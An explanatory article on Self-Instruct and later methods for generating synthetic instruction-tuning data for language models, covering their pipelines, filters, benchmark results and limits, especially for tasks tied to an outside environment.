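# Self-Instruct and synthetic instruction data for language models, and their limits in tasks tied to an environment

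## Instruction data and why models are asked to write it

Self-Instruct is a method for producing the data that trains a language model to follow instructions. Before Wang, Kordi and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Instruct* (2022), people wrote most of the tasks and answers in such data. Wang's group wrote only 175 tasks by hand, had a language model generate about 52,000 more along with answers, and then trained the same model on the result. Synthetic instruction datasets have since grown much larger, and *FineInstructions* (Patel and Raffel, 2026) describes a procedure that turns web documents into billions of instruction and answer pairs. Synthetic data works well for requests whose answers are themselves text. It works less well when a request involves something outside the text, such as a website, a database or a room, because a model can write a fluent task that nobody could carry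 out.

### From continuing text to following instructions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers build it by *pretraining*, which means running it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting its internal weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. A model that has only been pretrained is a *base model*. Much of the early work on synthetic instructions started from OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights (or parameters).

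Nothing in pretraining marks a request as something to carry out. On a web page, a request may be followed by an answer, but it may also be part of a list of similar requests or open a forum thread where nobody replied. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story requests, which would be a sensible way to continue a page of writing exercises. They chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior but did not choose among the outputs. Newer base models do the same. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) compares a recent 3-billion-parameter base model with an instruction-tuned one, and the base model continues the text of the instruction.

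Wang and colleagues tested how well GPT-3 follows instructions by giving it descriptions of 119 research tasks and scoring its outputs by word overlap with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored 6.8, while InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored 40.8. The test probably understates GPT-3's ability, because GPT-3 rarely stops once it has answered and the test let it continue. GPT-3 can already follow instructions to some extent, and the right prompt helps. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would make GPT-3 respond properly to requests. Judges preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the best prefix 71% of the time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the extra training, which used less than 2% of the compute and data of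 pretraining, as unlocking capabilities that GPT-3 already had.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) named this extra training *instruction tuning*. It continues training a pretrained model on tasks phrased as instructions, each with a suitable response. GPT-3 generated the following complete training example for Self-Instruct.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
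| Instruction | Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels. |
| Input | Word = "hello" |
| Output | Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2 |

An input and its output form one *instance* of an instruction, and an instruction can have many instances. The input can be empty, as with "write an essay about school safety".

Training on the example works much as pretraining does. Write $x$ for the instruction and input together, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the output, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns when its weights are $\theta$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

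$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The loss falls as the model, given the question about "hello", assigns more probability to "Length", then to "=" after "Length", and so on up to the marker that ends the output. Pretraining minimises the same kind of sum over all the tokens of a document. Instruction tuning uses text that always has a request followed by a fitting response, and it usually includes only some of the tokens in the sum. *Position* (2025) describes a setup that leaves out the request's tokens, so the model learns to produce responses but not requests.

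The hope is that a model will then respond properly to instructions that were not in its training data. Wei and colleagues tested this on a 137-billion-parameter model. They rewrote 62 existing research datasets as instructions, sorted them into twelve kinds of task, and tested the model on each kind after training it only on the others. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had worked examples in the prompt. Much of this gain came from the instructions, since training on the same inputs and outputs without them gave substantially worse results. But tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen kinds of task, and it helped on only three of seven tasks that already had the form of unfinished text.

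### What people had written by 2022

Wei and colleagues reused existing datasets because writing many tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. They wrote only ten templates per dataset by hand, about 620 in all. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) opened the work to volunteers. Its first author, Yizhong Wang, is also the first author of *Self-Instruct*. Eighty-eight contributors, some of them students on a university course, submitted tasks drawn mostly from existing datasets and crowdsourcing projects. One or two other experts reviewed each submission, typically over four to six rounds and several days, and crowd workers then commented on the English tasks.

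The project yielded 1,616 tasks with about 5 million instances, or some 3,100 per task. Adding new tasks improves performance on unseen tasks, whereas both this project and early experiments for Self-Instruct found that cutting the number of instances per task does not hurt it. The scarce material is therefore distinct instructions, which took the volunteers days of review.

The tasks were also the kind that researchers like, which tend to be ones a program can score. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors categorize requests from OpenAI's customers. About 18% were classification or question answering, which are common in research datasets, and about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. To test whether this difference mattered, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on the data of T0, a similar collection. They compared each with a copy fine-tuned on demonstrations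 by their own contractors. Judges preferred the FLAN version in about 30% of comparisons and the T0 version in about 27%. The comparison may have slightly favored the version trained on demonstrations, because the test requests came from the same platform as some of the training requests and the judges came from the same team as the demonstrators. Still, the margin is wide, and the mismatch in subject matter is a plausible cause.

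Those demonstrations were the other main source of human-written data in 2022, and OpenAI kept them private. About 40 contractors wrote responses to roughly 13,000 training prompts, in a dataset that was more than 96% English. Contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, while customers supplied 1,430. OpenAI needed the contractors' prompts because people seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, presumably having learned that it did not follow them. The 11,295 prompts contained fewer distinct instructions, since the team made several prompts from one instruction by attaching different examples to it. A university group had neither the customers nor the budget to collect comparable data.

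In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for an example from a human annotator, excluding the cost of designing the task, and put an example from a model at about $0.02. The 64,000 examples they trained on would therefore cost at least $32,000 from annotators and about $1,280 from a model. Only 56.5% of the generated examples they checked were correct, so a correct one cost nearer $0.035, about a fourteenth of the lower human figure. Inventing tasks also takes imagination, and crowd workers tend to fall back on a few predictable patterns.

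A base model can write new instructions even though it does not follow them. Given a numbered list of eight tasks, GPT-3 will likely continue with a ninth. This same tendency to continue text is why the request for a frog story failed.

Answers are harder to get than requests. Honovich and colleagues generated 2,000 examples in each of three ways and trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on each set. They then scored it by word overlap on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. When text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, wrote both requests and answers, the trained model scored 48.7. When untuned GPT-3 wrote the requests and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, it scored 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote both, it scored 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 often began with the right answer but kept writing. The 4.1 probably reflects the prompting more than GPT-3's knowledge. In the Self-Instruct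 pipeline, where the prompt includes worked examples and generation stops at the next task heading, GPT-3 produces usable answers more than half the time.

### Whose outputs the model learns from

The original Self-Instruct is a kind of self-training in which GPT-3 learns from data it generated. In *distillation*, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The training step is the same in both, and *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives the loss above as its formula for distillation, with the teacher supplying $y$. This may be why later work often calls both methods Self-Instruct.

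Alpaca did a lot to spread the looser usage. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started from the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks and described its 52,000 examples as being in the style of Self-Instruct. But text-davinci-003, a later instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, generated those examples for under $500, and they were used to train a different and much smaller model, Meta's LLaMA 7B. In a blind comparison by five of the paper's authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89, which is striking for a model below the size at which Wei and colleagues saw tuning hurt performance. The test covered only single-turn requests, and Taori and colleagues also found Alpaca prone to making things up, apparently more so than text-davinci-003. The terminology can be inconsistent even within one paper. *A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang,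 Liu and colleagues, 2024) classifies Self-Instruct as model self-improvement in its taxonomy, but a page or so later lists it as an example of distillation from a general model.

The requests and answers in an instruction dataset can come from different sources. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026), for instance, pairs about 250,000 requests from real chatbot users with answers from a teacher model.

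| Data | Requests from | Answers from | Model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT demonstrations, by Ouyang and colleagues | contractors, some customers | contractors | GPT-3 |
| Self-Instruct, by Wang and colleagues | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| Self-Instruct with new answers, same paper | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3 |
| Unnatural Instructions, by Honovich and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | T5, 11 billion parameters |
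| Alpaca, by Taori and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | LLaMA 7B |
| *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* | chatbot users | a teacher such as Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base |

The third row comes from the Self-Instruct paper. Wang and colleagues kept GPT-3's requests, replaced its answers with text-davinci-003's, and got a model that did 10% better in human ratings. The gain makes sense because a model trained on its own answers can become more consistent at responding and at stopping, but its only new sources of facts are the seed tasks and the filtering. A student model can also learn facts that were previously only in its teacher. It picks up the teacher's habits too, and Taori and colleagues trace Alpaca's short answers to text-davinci-003. Distillation also relies on earlier human labour, since someone first had to train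 the teacher to follow instructions, and OpenAI used contractors for this. The claim of needing almost no human annotation is therefore stronger for Self-Instruct than for Alpaca.

Since 2022, the distinction between training a model on its own outputs and distilling another model has become less clear. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may already have trained on other models' outputs. If so, rerunning Self-Instruct on one of them would involve some distillation, even if nobody intended it. Avoiding other models' outputs has become a deliberate choice. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) presents a version tuned only on human-made data, released to show that this was possible. It did worse on certain benchmarks than the other tuned version of Lucie.

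Whether people or models write the answers, this approach assumes that an answer is text and that a reader can judge its quality, perhaps with the help of an encyclopedia. A model can respond to "Write a poem about rain" from the request alone, and a reader can judge the poem without knowing anything about the person who asked. The assumption fails for "Cancel my 3 pm meeting" because the right outcome is a change in one particular calendar, which may have no meeting at 3 pm or may have two. The reply "Done, it's off your calendar" is fluent but false if the meeting is still there. Synthetic data included requests like this from the start. Wang and colleagues marked as fully valid an example with the instruction to compose an email to a friend and send it, although the output is only the text of an email and nobody sent it.

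## The Self-Instruct method step by step

Wang and colleagues began with a pool of 175 tasks, each with one instruction and one instance. The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote these without consulting existing datasets or the tasks they would later use for testing. The method then runs in a loop. GPT-3 extends a list of instructions from the pool with new ones, labels each new instruction as a classification task or not, and writes inputs and outputs for it. The researchers use simple rules to filter out some of the results and add the rest to the pool, where they can appear in later prompts. Once the pool is large enough, the researchers fine-tune GPT-3 on it.

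### Inventing instructions

Each prompt for new instructions lists eight existing ones, numbered Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:". Six come at random from the human-written tasks and two from tasks that GPT-3 generated earlier. GPT-3 continues the list until it stops on its own or reaches a length limit or "Task 16". One prompt can therefore yield at most seven instructions, so the finished dataset must have required at least about 7,500 prompts.

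Wang and colleagues included the two generated instructions to promote diversity. They don't explain why they kept six human-written ones, but these presumably stop new instructions from drifting too far from what people would write. Some odd or badly worded generated instructions will enter the pool, but they can make up at most two of the eight examples in a prompt.

The sampling settings also favor variety. *Temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable one. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7 to generate instructions, along with a penalty that makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the text, and a temperature of 0 for all later steps.

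### Writing inputs and outputs

The next step uses GPT-3 to identify whether a new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small, limited set of possible outputs. The prompt contains 31 seed instructions with the right answers, 12 yes and 19 no, followed by the new instruction. "Detect if the Reddit thread contains hate speech" is a yes, and "Given the name of an exercise, explain how to do it" is a no. The boundary is loose in places, since the researchers also marked "Select the oldest person from the list" as classification, although the possible outputs change with every list.

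If the answer is no, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. The prompt for this *input-first* approach contains several seed tasks with complete instances, followed by the new instruction. One seed task is to sort a list, and its instances are two lists with their sorted versions. Another is to convert 85°F to Celsius, which needs no input, so the output directly follows the instruction.

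Input-first generation worked badly for classification because the inputs were biased toward one label. When asked for examples of grammar error detection, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences. If 90% of the training examples had the output "no error", a model could get a low loss by always giving that answer without reading the sentence. The temperature of 0 probably made this worse, because always taking the most probable token turns a mild preference for correct sentences into a nearly fixed choice.

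For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order. In the *output-first* approach, GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one. For grammar error detection, it would write one sentence for "error" and another for "no error". This keeps the labels balanced even if GPT-3 tends to write one kind of sentence more often.

With this reversal, the label is correct only if GPT-3 writes an input that matches it. The inputs can also be too easy to tell apart. In the hate speech example from the prompt, the thread labeled "not hate speech" is about the best way to grill a steak. A model could classify that pair by topic and would learn little about heated arguments that stop short of hate speech. Wang and colleagues still list the difficulty of producing balanced labels among the method's problems.

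### Discarding near-duplicates

A language model that keeps continuing lists of tasks will repeat itself, so the pool accepts a new instruction only if it differs enough from every instruction already there. The measure of similarity is ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), introduced for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. It relies on the *longest common subsequence* of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. For texts $X$ and $Y$ with $m$ and $n$ words, write $\text{LCS}(X,Y)$ for the length of that series. Then

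$$R = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R+\beta^2 P}.$$

$R$ (recall) is the share of $X$ that $Y$ reproduces, and $P$ (precision) is the share of $Y$ that comes from $X$. The number $\beta$ sets their relative weight. With $\beta = 1$ they count equally, and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(X,Y)}{m+n},$$

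which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common.

The instructions "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the sky" have six and seven words. They share five words in the same order, "write a poem about the", so their score is $2 \times 5 / (6+7) = 10/13$, or 0.77. An instruction must score below 0.7 against everything in the pool, so the method discards whichever of the two arrives second as a duplicate.

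ROUGE-L compares wording rather than meaning, so the filter can keep two instructions that ask for much the same thing. "Summarise this article" and "Give the main points of the text" share no words, so they score 0 and both pass. The filter can also reject a task that is different. "Is this number even?" and "Is this number prime?" share three of four words and score 0.75, so the filter would drop one of them.

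The score also depends on word order. One of Lin's examples compares "police killed the gunman" with "the gunman police killed". All four words match, but only two can match in order, so the score is 0.5. An instruction with its clauses swapped can likewise score low enough to pass the filter.

The cut-off is fairly permissive for instructions of typical length. Two 16-word instructions count as duplicates only if they share at least 12 words in order, so changing five words is enough to avoid a match. Checking each accepted instruction against everything already in the pool requires about 1.4 billion comparisons over the whole run, although each one takes very little computation.

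Other rules are cruder. One discards instructions that contain words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because a text-only model usually cannot process them. Because this rule only matches words and does not check what the task needs, it would discard a question about a graph whose nodes and edges are written out as text. It let through "Find out if you have any friends who like to play football or chess", which GPT-3 answered with a Python function that loops over a list of friends. Further rules remove instructions that are very long or very short, outputs that repeat the input, exact copies of an instance, and instances that give different outputs for the same input.

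### The dataset and the training run

After filtering, Wang and colleagues had 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed task. GPT-3 labelled 11,584 of them as classification tasks. The instructions came with 82,439 instances, or about 1.6 each, far fewer per task than in Super-NaturalInstructions. The ratio is low because the researchers used a fixed set of seed tasks in the prompts for generating instances and ran each instruction through GPT-3 only once. About 44% of the instances have an empty input. The average instruction is 16 words long and the average output is 19.

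The researchers used a parser to extract the main verb and its object from each instruction, as in "write" and "essay", to see what kinds of task GPT-3 had invented. This worked for about half of the instructions. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, covered 14% of the dataset, so no small group of phrasings dominates it.

Generating the data cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. Fine-tuning took two passes through the data and cost another $338. The researchers also varied the layout of the examples to keep the model from depending on one format. They sometimes left out "Task:" before the instruction, or the labels "Input:" and "Output:", and they changed the number of line breaks.

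### How the tuned model performed

*PSA* (2023), a notice on OpenAI's forum, gave January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for the GPT-3 model that Wang and colleagues used and for the three InstructGPT versions they compared it with. Their results are still useful as evidence about the data, because most of the comparisons keep the underlying model fixed and change only its training data.

The first test was the 119 research tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with 100 instances of each. *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023), which uses the same test, says the tasks belong to 12 types and notes that ROUGE-L scores on such tasks agree quite well with human ratings. ROUGE-L scores for this test are multiplied by 100.

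For the second test, some of the researchers wrote 252 new tasks closer to what ordinary users might want, in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of these researchers rated the responses A (valid and satisfying), B (acceptable with minor flaws), C (relevant but with significant errors) or D (irrelevant or invalid). All the models in the table have 175 billion parameters.

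| Model | Research tasks, ROUGE-L | Rated A, of 252 | Rated A or B, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |

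OpenAI trained InstructGPT-001 on human demonstrations in roughly the way Wang and colleagues trained their model on generated ones, so it is the fairest comparison. Self-Instruct scored within a point of it on the research tasks. On the user tasks, the gap was about 5 percentage points counting A and B ratings as successes, and 6 counting only A ratings. The later versions were well ahead, with 168 A ratings for InstructGPT-002 and 192 for InstructGPT-003, but OpenAI had trained them with more data and other techniques.

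The rise from 6.8 to 39.9 overstates the improvement, because ROUGE-L gives very low scores to answers that run on, as GPT-3's tend to. If the reference answer is the single word "positive" and a model writes "positive" followed by 99 other words, it scores $2 \times 1/(1+100)$, or about 2 out of 100. T5-LM, an 11-billion-parameter model that also had no instruction tuning, scored 25.7. A good part of the gain therefore probably came from learning to answer briefly and stop.

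The user tasks are better evidence that the generated data taught something more. Each dataset helped most on the tasks it resembled. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions gave a much higher score on the research tasks than training on the Self-Instruct data, but fewer A ratings on the user tasks. Adding Super-NaturalInstructions to the Self-Instruct data also lowered the number of A ratings, from 112 to 83.

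People who designed the method also wrote and graded this second test. They hid the models' names and shuffled the responses to reduce the risk of bias. The two raters worked independently and agreed fairly well on whether a response was acceptable, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75. Their agreement on the four separate grades was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58.

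When the tuned model fails, it often produces the wrong kind of text for the instruction. Asked to write a Jira ticket (an entry in a project-tracking program) for onboarding a new employee, it wrote a message asking a manager how onboarding works. Asked to turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration, it repeated the sentence almost unchanged.

### How much data the method needs

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on smaller samples of the data and rated the resulting models on the same 252 tasks. Performance rose with the number of instructions but almost levelled off after about 16,000, so the last two-thirds of the dataset added very little. On the research tasks, performance levelled off much earlier, when the number of instructions was still in the hundreds. The researchers suggest that this is because the generated tasks are unlike those in Super-NaturalInstructions.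 The early plateau would also fit with a model that mainly needed to learn the form of an answer, which takes few examples. Past 16,000 instructions, using better answers from text-davinci-003 raised the ratings more than adding instructions did.

The smallest sample contained only the 175 seed tasks. A model tuned on it earned an A on 31.0% of the user tasks, slightly more than the 29.4% for a model tuned on 50,000 instances from Super-NaturalInstructions but less than the 44.4% for the full dataset. Judged by A ratings, the human-written seed tasks accounted for about 70% of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and the generated data accounted for the other 30%.

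Wang and colleagues ask why the method works and consider two extreme views. In the first, models need human feedback to learn things that pretraining did not teach them well. In the second, human feedback is optional. The seed-only result is evidence against the first view, since 175 short examples cannot teach a model much that it did not know. It only partly supports the second, because people wrote those examples and the experiment had no version without them.

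### Limitations

Wang and colleagues expect the method to inherit the weaknesses of the model that generates the data. Language models do best with what is common in their pretraining text and gain least in rare contexts, so Self-Instruct may mostly improve their performance on familiar kinds of task, and they may still handle unusual or creative instructions unreliably. The method may also work best with large models, which would put it out of reach for groups with little computing power. The researchers left the effect of model size for others to study, but they note that tuning on human-written data has the same drawback.

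Their third concern is that the loop could amplify social biases, such as stereotypes about gender or race, because the model trains on its own output. Their experiments did not measure this, but another paper with the same first author provides some indirect evidence. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on each of twelve instruction datasets and then prompted it to produce hateful text. The untuned model did so 82.6% of the time. Ten of the datasets lowered that figure, but the Self-Instruct data raised it to 89.3%.

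In the same comparison, tuning on the Self-Instruct data lowered LLaMA 13B's scores on all five ability tests for which the untuned model had a score.

| Test | LLaMA 13B | After tuning on Self-Instruct data |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3 | 30.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM) | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 39.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions in several languages (TyDiQA) | 43.2 | 41.3 |
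| Programming (Codex-Eval) | 28.6 | 12.5 |

Most of the other datasets also lowered scores on mathematics and multilingual questions, probably because they contain few examples of either. The drops in factual knowledge and programming are more specific to Self-Instruct, and the researchers suspect that the poor quality of base GPT-3's data caused them. This does not contradict the earlier results, which came from a different setup. In 2022, GPT-3 trained on data it had written itself and was tested on whether it followed instructions. LLaMA 13B trained on another model's data, including its errors, and was tested mostly on knowledge and skill.

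Nobody can now repeat the original experiment exactly, and OpenAI is also closing the kind of self-serve fine-tuning service that Wang and colleagues used. From January 6, 2027, existing customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. The loop does not depend on GPT-3, however. CAMEL-AI's open-source toolkit includes a version in which users supply their own file of seed instructions and choose how many human-written instructions go into each round.

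## Other ways of generating instructions

Each Self-Instruct prompt contains eight existing instructions, and GPT-3 continues the list. Later methods also generate tasks and answers and then train on them, but they change what goes into the prompt. It may contain a few complete examples, one instruction to rewrite, a topic, a web page, or a description of a person. In one method, the prompt contains only the marker that opens a user's message. The choice matters because a model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to return similar tasks.

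### A few examples of other tasks

For Unnatural Instructions, Honovich and colleagues started with only 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, divided into five sets of three. Each prompt contains one set and ends with the heading for a fourth example. The model, text-davinci-002, completes that example by writing an instruction, an input and any constraints on the answer, such as "output True or False". It then generates the output from a second prompt.

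Self-Instruct puts newly chosen examples in every prompt, whereas Honovich and colleagues generated 68,478 examples from five prompts, or about 13,700 from each. Nearly all the variety therefore came from random token sampling. They excluded only very unlikely tokens, sampling from the most probable ones that together made up 99% of the probability. For the outputs, where they wanted accuracy, they always took the most probable token. They also had a model rephrase each instruction, usually in two ways and often less formally, which raised the total to 240,670 examples without adding new tasks.

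Of the 87 faulty examples in their sample of 200, 43 had a wrong output and 35 had an input that did not fit the instruction. Only nine had an instruction that made no sense, so text-davinci-002 was much better at inventing tasks than at completing them. Some faulty examples could still be useful for training. According to one instruction, the input would be a list of countries and capitals, but it was only a clue about a capital on two continents. The output was Istanbul, which lies on two continents but is not a capital.

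Taori and colleagues generated Alpaca's training data from the Self-Instruct seed tasks with a stronger model, text-davinci-003, but the owner of such a model can restrict the use of its outputs. OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competitors, which was one reason they limited Alpaca to academic research. Alpaca also misidentified Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma. The mistake could have come from the generated data or from gaps in LLaMA 7B's pretraining.

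The main weakness of prompting with examples is that the new tasks resemble the examples. *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism of Self-Instruct. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Chan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that most of the diversity in such data comes from the seed examples, so generating more data soon stops helping.

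### Rewriting an instruction to make it harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which prompts ChatGPT to write a new version of one existing instruction. Five of its six prompts make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding data such as a table or code. The sixth produces a new instruction in the same domain but on a rarer subject. The program picks one of the six at random for each rewrite.

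The prompts for harder versions specify an instruction that is only "a bit harder" and that people can still understand and answer, and most limit the addition to 10 to 20 words. The following invented example shows two rounds.

| Round | Change | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Suggest a dinner recipe. |
| 1 | Add a constraint | Suggest a dinner recipe that takes under 30 minutes to cook and contains no dairy or nuts. |
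| 2 | Require more reasoning | Suggest a dinner recipe that takes under 30 minutes to cook and contains no dairy or nuts, then list the ingredients with prices and work out the cost per serving for six people. |

ChatGPT also answers each new instruction. The method discards a rewrite if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, if it contains leftover phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if the answer has no real content. It also discards the rewrite if the answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", which usually means that ChatGPT could not do the task. After discarding a rewrite, the method returns the original to the pool for another attempt. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into 250,000. If that total includes the originals, about 95% of the rewrites survived.

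The rule about "sorry" filters out impossible tasks only when ChatGPT responds that it cannot do them. The second rewrite in the example above requires prices but doesn't name a shop or a date. ChatGPT could easily make up the prices, and the rewrite would pass.

To test the method, the researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of the instructions to produce WizardLM, and compared it with a version of Alpaca whose training answers had been replaced with ChatGPT's. WizardLM scored 6.2% higher when GPT-4 graded the responses. Because ChatGPT wrote the training answers for both models, the difference came mostly from the instructions, although Alpaca also had fewer of them. Human judges preferred ChatGPT to WizardLM overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%, but preferred WizardLM on the hardest instructions, by 42.9% to 35.0%. GPT-4's grades favored ChatGPT on the hard ones too. The researchers suggest that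 people gave extra credit for neat formatting, so the human result is weak evidence that WizardLM handled hard tasks better.

Evol-Instruct can make a dataset harder, but it mostly stays within the subjects the dataset already covers. Even the sixth prompt is a request for an instruction in the same domain.

### Topics, syllabuses and personas

NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron Personas* warns that a model asked for 10,000 customer queries, with no other guidance, will return 10,000 similar ones. One solution is to choose a different subject for each prompt in advance.

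Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called Self-Align in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. To the 175 Self-Instruct seeds, they added 20 descriptions of types of questions that a model might be unable to answer or might get wrong, such as those that need legal expertise, knowledge of future events or real-time information. The base model, LLaMA 65B, first proposes topics for each type, such as water, and then writes instructions that combine the type with a topic.

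The same model writes the answers. Its prompt includes 16 principles and five worked examples, including the question of who is president of the United States in 2025. In the example answer, the assistant says that its knowledge ends in 2021 and suggests checking an up-to-date source. Training on such answers can teach a model to admit what it does not know, but it does not give the model a way to find out. The 20 types also limit the range of questions, since someone has to think of each type first.

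Li, Dong and colleagues built a much larger list for their method, GLAN, and modeled it on a school curriculum. GPT-4 proposed fields of human knowledge and skill, and human annotators removed the poor or redundant ones, leaving 126 disciplines. GPT-4 then listed 100 to 200 subjects for each discipline and wrote a syllabus for each subject. Each syllabus has 10 to 30 class sessions, with about five key concepts per session. To create a task, the program picks one or two sessions and up to five of their concepts. GPT-4 writes a homework question that uses those concepts, and GPT-3.5 writes the answer.

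This produces a vast number of possible prompts. One session with five concepts allows 31 selections. Two sessions have ten concepts between them, and the number of ways to choose two to five concepts with at least one from each session is

$$\sum_{i=2}^{5}\left[\binom{10}{i}-2\binom{5}{i}\right]=575.$$

A 20-session syllabus has 190 pairs of sessions, so it allows about 110,000 selections. With around 19,000 subjects, that gives some 2 billion possible prompts. Many would lead to nearly the same question, but the researchers' 10 million examples used at most 0.5% of these prompts.

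GLAN's results suggest that the data improved skills more than knowledge. Training raised the score of Mistral 7B, a base model, from 43.4 to 80.8 on school mathematics and from 28.0 to 48.8 on a programming test. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, the score rose only from 62.3 to 62.9. The method's weakness is that it turns every subject into homework questions. The curriculum includes vocational subjects such as retailing, but the questions do not involve an actual shop and its stock.

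Chan and colleagues argue that, outside a narrow field, nobody can list every topic at every level of detail, so they instead vary the person the model writes for. To build their collection, Persona Hub, they showed a model passages from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write or like each one. A passage from a mathematics textbook might yield a description of a specialist in that branch. Children and others who are less visible online would rarely come up this way, so the researchers also asked the model who has a close relationship with each persona. For example, a nurse at a children's hospital leads to a young patient. They repeated this step six times and removed near-duplicates, which left just over 1 billion descriptions, typically one or two sentences long.

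The prompt for a new task can then be as simple as "create a math problem" plus a persona. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million math problems this way and GPT-4o solve them. Two experts checked 200 of the harder problems and found only seven invalid, for reasons like missing or contradictory information. Qwen2-7B, trained on most of the data, scored 64.9% on a test of competition problems, while the developer's instruction-tuned version scored 49.6%. GPT-4o, which supplied the training solutions, scored 76.6% on the same test, so distillation probably accounts for much of the gain.

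A persona changes the subject and point of view of a task but provides few facts. *DeepPersona* (2025) calls current synthetic personas shallow and simplistic. They also may not reflect a real population, and *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes reliably generating personas for a target population as an unsolved problem. This mismatch matters less for mathematics problems than for data meant to represent a specific group, such as the adults of one country.

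### An empty user turn

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that an instruction-tuned model can write requests without any seed, topic or persona. Chat models read a conversation as one text, in which special markers show where the user's message begins and ends. Magpie gives the model only the marker that opens the user's message, and the model continues with a message that a user might plausibly send. The program then adds the markers that end the message and open the assistant's reply, and the same model writes an answer.

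Xu and colleagues generated 4 million examples in this way with two versions of Llama 3, using 820 hours of processor time. Somewhat surprisingly, this works even on models whose developers left the request's tokens out of the loss. Xu and colleagues suspect that such models retain some memory of what instructions look like. Pretraining may also be part of the reason, because the web contains many questions.

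After training on the data, the base version of Llama 3 8B beat Meta's instruction-tuned version on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares responses. Meta had trained its version on more than 10 million examples, with further training on preferences.

The method gives developers little control over the kinds of requests the model generates. More than half of the requests from the larger model were for information, and creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics were less common. Developers can steer the output by first describing the chatbot, for instance as a mathematics tutor, but they must then choose the subjects themselves. The method also requires direct access to the model's input text, so Xu and colleagues used models with downloadable weights.

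### Instructions for existing documents

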